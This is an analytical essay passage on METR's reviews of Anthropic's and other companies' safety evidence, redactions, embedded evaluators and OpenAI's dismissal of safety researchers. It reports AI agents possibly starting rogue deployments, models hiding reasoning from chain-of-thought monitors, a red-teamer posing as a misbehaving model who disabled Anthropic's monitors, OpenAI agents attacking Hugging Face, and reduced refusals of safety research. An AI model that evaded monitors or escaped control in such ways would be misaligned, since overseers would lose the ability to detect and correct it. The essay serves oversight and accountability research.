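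An observer has many of the same limits as the reviewers, however. Wagner could not see what Meta's staff discussed among themselves, and he joined in June 2020, about three months after the academics had begun to choose their questions. Although he had spent hundreds of hours in the project's meetings and described many of its weaknesses in the interview, he did not mention the emergency measures, a flaw that outside critics found.

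His own access also came by invitation, and anyone who spends that long with a research team may grow fond of it. His published criticism is some evidence that he remained independent. Reviewers can also describe their own process, as METR has done for its reviews of AI companies' unpublished safety evidence, but then they are judging an arrangement they may want to continue.

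## METR's reviews of AI companies' unpublished safety evidence

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. It is funded by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, although they give it substantial free use of their models. It still depends on them for access to unreleased models and the internal evidence behind their safety claims. Between October 2025 and October 2026, it published four reviews of Anthropic's evidence and a joint report on four companies. It also published the terms of much of this work and, in one case, an account of how its need for good relations with the companies had affected what it wrote.

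### Tests without a right to speak

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and was renamed when it became a separate organisation in December 2023. Before that, it had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people mistook these tests for audits, so METR clarified in 2024 that it had audited neither model. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release.

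METR had also seen too little to judge the models properly. OpenAI did not let it fine-tune GPT-4. Fine-tuning trains a model further and can bring out abilities that ordinary use does not reveal. METR never had access to the released version, which was better in some respects that mattered to the test. Its chance of finding a flaw (*d*) was therefore low, and its chance of reporting one to the public (*s*) depended on what the company allowed.

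### The pilot report on sabotage, October 2025

In a risk report, an AI company makes its case for how dangerous its models are, often keeping a fuller version private. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a flaw in code or corrupting safety research. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models at the time very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

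METR had far better access in 2025 than in 2023. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received a draft on 20 August that showed the full text and the planned redactions. Anthropic also shared its staff's draft review, samples of data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and internal evidence from an earlier decision about how capable Claude Opus 4 was. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

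METR then wrote down the assumptions behind its assessment and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that Anthropic had withheld nothing its researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. At Meta, Wagner had heard that the company's researchers answered precise questions truthfully but seldom volunteered anything. A question as broad as METR's partly makes up for that.

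METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees in private. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one volunteer, which was a very limited check. That person described nothing substantially different from Anthropic's answers.

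The questions did uncover one error. Companies can watch for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If training penalises a model for writing down bad reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out of the text and act on it anyway. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's own staff had missed the error, and no reader of the public version could have caught it.

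METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. It thought Anthropic was overconfident on some points, mainly because a model might behave badly without writing out its reasoning, or might recognise a test without saying so. It considered the redactions reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to add some public explanation where a redacted passage supported an important claim about how the models compared with earlier ones. METR could not directly verify the estimates in that passage. It acknowledged at the time that it had taken many answers on trust, and that its methods would not have worked against a company trying to game the review.

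A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to examine the review before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its own report, which is what private discussions between a reviewer and a sponsor should achieve. But METR did not publish the earlier draft, so readers cannot tell which issues Anthropic fixed and which ones it persuaded METR to drop.

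### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

METR removed that difficulty in its next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR began the review on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR revised its review, dropping two significant issues and six minor ones. METR then published both versions of the review, with a list of what it had removed.

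One of the dropped criticisms was that Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals, although such goals could also arise earlier in training. Anyone can now compare that criticism with the revised report and decide whether Anthropic dealt with it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) labels several issues "resolved by private correspondence". In one case, Anthropic had reported that the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier ones, and METR objected that Anthropic had not explained why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained privately. METR may have been right to accept the explanation, but readers don't know what it was and have to trust METR's judgment, as they had to trust the secret panels of the 1960s.

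METR read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of its report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto it entirely. It used these powers once, when METR reworded its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model's. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had vetoed the review, people could at least have asked where it was.

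The published text includes details that a sponsor might have wanted removed. Anthropic had told METR privately that there were methodological problems in one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a side task without being noticed. Correcting them would probably have made the model look less capable, and so less worrying. METR disclosed the problems and added that they had slightly raised its expectation of uncaught errors elsewhere in the report. It also disclosed that Anthropic's automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, although a basic human check of those tasks had reassured METR.

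METR's sharpest criticism was about a staff survey. Anthropic needed to show that Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, and reported that none of 16 employees thought it could within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Anthropic had published the original answers when it released the model, so an outsider could have made this criticism without special access.

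METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because of evidence that Anthropic did not control. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Rejecting the argument and accepting the conclusion, May 2026

METR's next review, published on 8 May, covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether the company's models might take over research and development in some field and so cause a catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk very low. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this, a wider gap between argument and conclusion than in the previous review.

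Anthropic had again relied on an internal survey, this one about how staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-judged answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

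METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields since its release.

The absence of public reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated a research field might well keep quiet about it. METR's own tests are stronger evidence because they did not depend on Anthropic's account. METR also opened by telling the public that the argument failed, which makes it unlikely that METR was looking for a way to agree with Anthropic. By contrast, the two memos on the CIA's interrogations, one admiring and one doubtful, both went to Porter Goss in secret, and neither pointed out an error in the agency's own figures.

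METR again published an original and an updated review, and recommended reading the original. The updated one, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, but METR still judged the support for the conclusion inadequate.

### A lighter review, October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR reviewed that section of the report on 20 October.

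METR had less information this time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could again have vetoed the review, although METR had said seven months earlier that it wanted to do without general vetoes. Anthropic redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, METR made small changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on a widely read AI blog, wrote in a heading that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

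The reviewers had started their work before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team was getting access close to an employee's. They expected later work to have different terms.

Anthropic did not use its veto, but METR agreed with the company's main conclusion in all three reviews for which it described Anthropic's rights over the text (October 2025, March 2026 and October 2026). Nobody has therefore seen what Anthropic would do with a review that rejected its main conclusion. Anthropic also continued to redact after one review was published unredacted. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

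### How METR made the Frontier Risk Report

In the Anthropic reviews, METR criticised an argument that the company had written. For a larger project in early 2026, METR chose its own question, which was whether the AI agents that companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

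Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. It also supplied unpublished information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which parts of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which appeared in May. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on negotiating the agreements.

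METR's main conclusion in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them very hard to shut down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections and additions after their comments. These terms were better than those of the Anthropic reviews for which METR described a right of approval. Other terms were weaker, and METR listed them in a footnote to its executive summary, writing that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

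### The silent exit

Any company could leave the pilot for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the use of its unpublished information. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn.

Outsiders can't tell whether a company started the review and then withdrew. The public report names the four companies that stayed, and it would look the same if a fifth had left. For example, METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon is not in the report. The listing may well refer to separate work, and it is not evidence that Amazon withdrew. Readers have no way to find out whether it did.

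Such departures could make an industry look safer than it is. If 30% of AI companies had a serious problem that METR would find, and half of those companies (and no others) left after reading their private reports, about 18% of the remaining companies would have such a problem. A reader who didn't know about the departures would take 18% as the rate for all AI companies. If METR could announce who had left, readers could treat a departure as a warning.

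That is also the best argument for keeping withdrawals secret. A company might leave because its lawyers objected or its engineers had no time, and outsiders would assume the worst. A company that feared this might refuse to join. METR was asking for unusually deep access under agreements that had no template, and it may have had to choose between letting companies leave without public notice and running a smaller pilot or none at all.

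The option to leave probably also affected METR's reviews of companies that stayed. The two sides settled what METR could disclose while the company could still leave without hurting its reputation, so METR had a reason not to fight hard over any single sentence.

### What METR left out

METR admitted in a footnote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It gave four examples, including the silent exit.

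METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. The companies could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. The published evidence for those claims, some of which were alarming, is therefore somewhat weaker than the evidence METR saw.

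METR had also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. This seems reasonable if METR applied the same test to flattering claims, but it does not say whether it did. If it cut weakly supported criticisms and kept equally weak compliments, the report would lean towards the companies even if every sentence in it were honest.

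Finally, METR had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Comparing the four might have been unfair to whichever had told METR the most, because its problems would have been the best documented. A company that expected this would have told METR less the next time. Still, a regulator or a customer would find such comparisons very useful, and the fear of coming last might push a company to improve.

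METR wrote that it stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations" and that later assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

### How far dependence shaped the reports

For most of the reviewers described so far, historians and journalists have had to infer the effect of access from letters, recordings and votes. METR reported the effect itself, in a footnote. This is strong evidence that the effect existed, since METR had nothing obvious to gain by inventing it. The footnote is much weaker evidence of the effect's size, because METR was assessing its own judgement and wanted the companies to return for a similar exercise it planned for late 2026.

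The examples fit the condition *B* > *q* × *V* rather well, since it suggests that reviewers will publish serious findings and drop moderate ones. METR kept its worrying main conclusion and gave up supporting details, marginal criticisms and rankings. If so, a reader can trust the main conclusion more than the absence of lesser complaints. This account may be too generous, because moderate findings can add up. Together, a dozen small lapses in monitoring at one company might matter more to a regulator than any single lapse, and holding each one separately to a high bar would hide the pattern.

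METR is not a captured reviewer. In March it reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR also criticised Anthropic's survey in March and May, and Anthropic kept inviting it back. So Anthropic, at least, did not punish this kind of criticism, and METR's estimate of *q* may have been higher than it needed to be. The other three companies have no comparable record, and METR's choices in the Frontier Risk Report had to suit all four.

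In the same June newsletter, METR told its supporters that the Frontier Risk Report was more rigorous than any earlier independent study of catastrophic AI risks, and that the depth of access had let it reach a conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The newsletter did not mention the silent exit or the redactions. METR probably meant technical caveats, and a six-page newsletter has to leave things out, but a donor who read only the newsletter would think the report more independent than METR had described it in May.

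Nobody has yet repeated METR's review with the same access and no need to be invited back. Such a review would show how much METR had held back, though it might settle less than a second inspection of a factory chimney would. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that anyone can yet audit AI risk in the usual sense. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that AI companies do not make the kind of standardised claims that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Two honest reviewers could read the same files and disagree about whether a risk was "low" or "very low". METR's plainest corrections to Anthropic were about counting, probably because reviewers would agree on whether an employee had answered a survey question.

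## METR's staff inside Anthropic, August to November 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. By then a METR team had spent about a month studying Anthropic's internal data to work out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its answer on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

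### Amodei's commitment and the October terms

Outside evaluators used to test mainly a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and in that time a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and nobody can learn about those from the model alone. Models can also recognise tests, which makes their behaviour during tests less informative. Apollo tests AI models and was moving towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain if companies accepted the argument, but the first two reasons are sound.

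Anthropic's announcement *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes embedded evaluators who would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to employees. They could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic conceded that there were not yet any standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

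Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge is general enough that each company can pick its own evaluator and negotiate what the evaluator may see and publish.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the team's tools were roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on misalignment.

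Under these terms METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still make METR redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. Сизов's examples are customer data, attorney-client privileged material and model architecture details. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

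METR had said in March that it wanted agreements without a veto, and its agreement with Anthropic had none. It had published its own approach to risk assessment the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR wrote in November that this approach gave it the right to disclose whether a company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. In the Frontier Risk Report that spring, companies had removed supporting details without any note to the reader.

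Anthropic also requires its evaluators to have expertise, which includes knowing how a test can mislead, and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic. Operational dependence is harder to avoid, since METR's embedded staff work in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's tools and would have little to assess without that access.

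Anthropic also chose the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. If some of Anthropic's money pays Accenture's evaluators, they will be closer to the position of the Gujarat auditors, whom the factories paid, than METR is. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI.

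Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, embedded evaluators may grow close to the people they see every day, as David Beim found at the New York Fed, or meet resistance from their own superiors, as Carmen Segarra did. But METR has less power than bank examiners, because banks must by law answer their supervisors' questions, while Anthropic admits METR by choice. METR does have more freedom to publish its findings than bank examiners, who may not publish theirs.

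### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's assessment of research speed ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Amodei's essay and overlapped with the new arrangement for only two weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, which comes to some 27 weeks of one person's work.

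Anthropic gave METR's team data on each main stage of training and the computing power it used, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also shared staffing figures, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. The team interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

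Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, which could mean that they had some access. Brinsa reports more specifically that METR neither asked for nor received access to try these models. The two statements are compatible, and in either case METR's evidence about the newest models consisted of scores that Anthropic supplied.

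This is a weaker position than METR held in the Frontier Risk Report and its May review, where it could rely partly on its own tests of the models. METR chose not to ask for the models this time, so outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's scores. It may have made that choice because it wanted to measure a trend over more than two years and had only eleven weeks. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said of the October arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

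METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The figures may have been unflattering or merely too sensitive to share, and the decision alone does not show which. METR told readers about the cancellation, whereas a company could have left the spring pilot without anyone knowing.

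### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Most of the team held this view, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the argument rests on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

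The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The newest models are also approaching the top scores on the benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks less able to measure further progress.

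METR's access made the most visible difference by including unreleased models. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out that reading. He notes that the added data raised the estimate from about 1.7, in a document Anthropic had published with one of its models, to about 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR dated models that were never publicly released by the day when most Anthropic employees could first use them.

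METR then tried to work out what had caused the speedup. It was confident that training compute had not simply grown faster. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. With the old pace set at 1 and the new one at 2, AI would supply 0.8 of the increase, so without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

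In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but both figures could be true. If a project took ten days, half spent writing code and half waiting for a training run, making the coding 12 times faster would cut the project to about 5.4 days, and the researcher would get through projects 1.8 times as fast. This calculation omits a further gain described by one employee, who said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

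### Two versions of the August report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR also read. There, Anthropic's best guess was slightly under two, and it considered an overestimate more likely than an underestimate, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

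The public sentence was accurate, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But it fits a speedup of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Someone with that expectation could have read the August report and found no reason to change their mind.

The wording also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal post that Mowshowitz quotes. Cotra read the assessment alongside Anthropic's scaling policy and thought the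 company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the review is about July and Cotra's post is about the autumn.

This comparison is good evidence that access can be worth having. An uncleared reader had one sentence, while METR could see the estimate, the direction in which Anthropic thought it erred, and the doubt that the public version left out. It is also some evidence of candour on both sides. METR said publicly that Anthropic's statement was less informative than it should have been, and declined to endorse the company's position on the threshold. Anthropic could have redacted any non-public information from METR's review, but it let readers see how the private report differed. However, the gap was only a fairly mild embarrassment, and candour would have been harder if METR had found a false public statement.

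### Evidence the public cannot read

The redaction terms for the two November publications were broader than those Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR wrote that the company could redact any non-public information, not only information in narrow categories. An older agreement probably applied, since the work had begun in August. Anthropic redacted heavily, so METR could share its highest-level conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

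| Evidence | What METR had | What readers got |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | Scores, and the date each model reached most employees | The trend with these models included |
| Employees' views | About 15 interviews and informal polls | Some remarks and the average answer |
| Progress in training methods | Estimates | Redacted |
| Key intermediate measures | The figures | Redacted |
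| Bottlenecks and forecasts | Details | METR's conclusion that it saw no obvious bottleneck |
| Split of compute between capabilities and safety | Nothing, because Anthropic dropped the check | A note that it had done so |

Mowshowitz took the published benchmark analysis to be only the argument that METR was allowed to make, and inferred that the redacted evidence supported a stronger one. That may be right, but METR described much of that evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Redaction does the most damage when evidence is ambiguous, because readers then have to trust METR's weighing of the figures as well as its accuracy in reporting them. METR itself wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

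Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. The Associated Press reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions on X. He accepted that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

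The argument about other labs is reasonable for a company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down. Rivals could use an account of what limits research speed at a leading lab to decide where to spend their money. But a company worried only about its profits would black out the same passages and could give the same reason. METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

In September, Cotra had proposed a stricter standard in the essay expressing doubt that anyone could yet audit AI risk. Cotra argued that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence for their conclusions. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could make the difficult judgment calls themselves.

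Cotra expected three benefits. Companies would learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could take part in arguments about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra thought METR's report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face had come quite close to the ideal, because a careful reader could interpret its evidence about as well as Cotra could. Even for that report, METR had not shared its code or prompts.

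The November assessment falls far short of that standard. Cotra's first benefit conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's reason for redacting. Cotra wants rivals to learn from what evaluators publish and Anthropic does not, but Cotra was thinking of methods for aligning and monitoring models, which a company could publish while hiding what makes its research fast. The redactions hurt the third benefit most, because outsiders cannot tell from the published text whether METR weighed the hidden evidence well. Cotra had conceded only that redactions would make perfect transparency impossible.

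Congress or a second evaluator could check METR's judgment without giving the evidence to Anthropic's rivals. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and was willing to accept redactions in return, but urged Congress to subpoena the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. The Senate committee that studied the CIA's interrogations got its documents by threatening a subpoena. A second evaluator with the same access could redo the estimates that Anthropic blacked out and publish only whether it agreed. Anthropic already has other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio. A second estimate would be most useful for the 80% figure, where METR relied most on judgment.

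Future reports under the October terms will show whether narrow categories make much difference. Estimates of bottlenecks, for example, do not obviously fall under customer data, legal advice or model architecture. But those were only examples, and Anthropic may have other categories that cover such estimates.

### Funding, free tokens and job offers

METR's critics also question whether it is independent enough to be trusted with evidence that others can't see. Bass (2026) made the harshest version of this criticism in a post on X a few days after Amodei's essay became public. By Bass's account, Good Ventures, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and is the main funder of a network of AI safety groups that includes METR. These groups would lose money if Anthropic failed, so Bass concluded that METR was in effect on Anthropic's payroll.

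The last step goes too far, since a donor's shares are not a salary, but the indirect interest could still be real. Its size depends on how much of METR's income comes from Good Ventures and on whether the foundation would cut its grants if the stock fell. Bass's post does not settle either point. METR announced in October 2024 that it had support from the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists, and in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *Why donate?* says that METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that they direct. This rule stops Anthropic's staff from paying their own reviewer, but it does not cover a foundation that owns Anthropic stock.

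Bass also argued that frightening reports help Anthropic by creating hype for its models and support for regulation that might favour it. This argument deserves more attention than the payroll charge. In most of the earlier cases, an alarming report was plainly bad news for the sponsor, so it was evidence that the reviewer had not deferred. An alarming report is weaker evidence here. The news that Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as before will alarm people who fear losing control of AI, but it may also attract investors, and it supports what Amodei had been saying since September.

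Other facts count against the idea that METR wrote what Anthropic wanted. Its finding about the early-warning threshold was unwelcome to Anthropic, which had told the public it was still below a factor of two. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so something it saw inside the company changed its mind. The evidence may have been strong, or the team may have overrated it, as Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger that people who have just read secret information tend to do. Readers can't judge which explanation is right without the redacted pages.

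Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models during the assessment, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Other companies give METR free use of their models too, and METR also uses this free service for research and engineering. Losing it would hurt METR, but it creates less dependence than access to confidential information does. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could buy much of the same service, but it could not buy a look at Anthropic's unreleased benchmark scores.

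One member of the METR team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The case fits Bass's complaint that people in AI safety move among the same few organisations. That the person declined is mildly reassuring, though they may have done part of the work while still considering the offer. Bank examiners in states that often lost staff to finance were no more lenient than others, but an examiner who hopes to work for some bank one day need not please the one under examination. Few companies besides Anthropic could offer a METR researcher similar work, so each matters more as a prospective employer.

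With two and a half people, METR had little room to keep conflicted staff off the project. Having so few people also limits how much of a large company's research it can check. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of advanced models go wrong, and most people who know this learned it at AI companies or in the small groups that study them. An evaluator with no social ties to the company would probably be less able to find its mistakes (a lower *d*), even if more willing to report them.

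According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself acknowledged the remaining problem, telling readers that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This is the *q* × *V* of the earlier model, applied to METR's own report. The October terms let METR say whether it considers a redaction justified, but in November it reported only how much Anthropic had removed, not whether the removals were justified. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it agreed with them. A judgment on the redactions would be more informative from an evaluator that did not depend on Anthropic for future access.

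## OpenAI's dismissals and its embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with a similar one, promising independent evaluators "employee-like" access to OpenAI's internal systems. Within three weeks OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on an investigation alongside outside evaluators. In November it agreed to admit staff from four outside organisations, on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

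### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face that summer, and Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, which was investigating from outside. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

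OpenAI said that it had acted after an investigation, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company sent its staff a memo about the matter.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. They denied leaking material for an article in The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had hurt their campaign for limits on such designs. Korbak wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on, and that he had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni, who had been negotiating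 commitments between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable, said he had checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work.

An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting. She said that the IT department had failed to remove the access when she asked, and that she had then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

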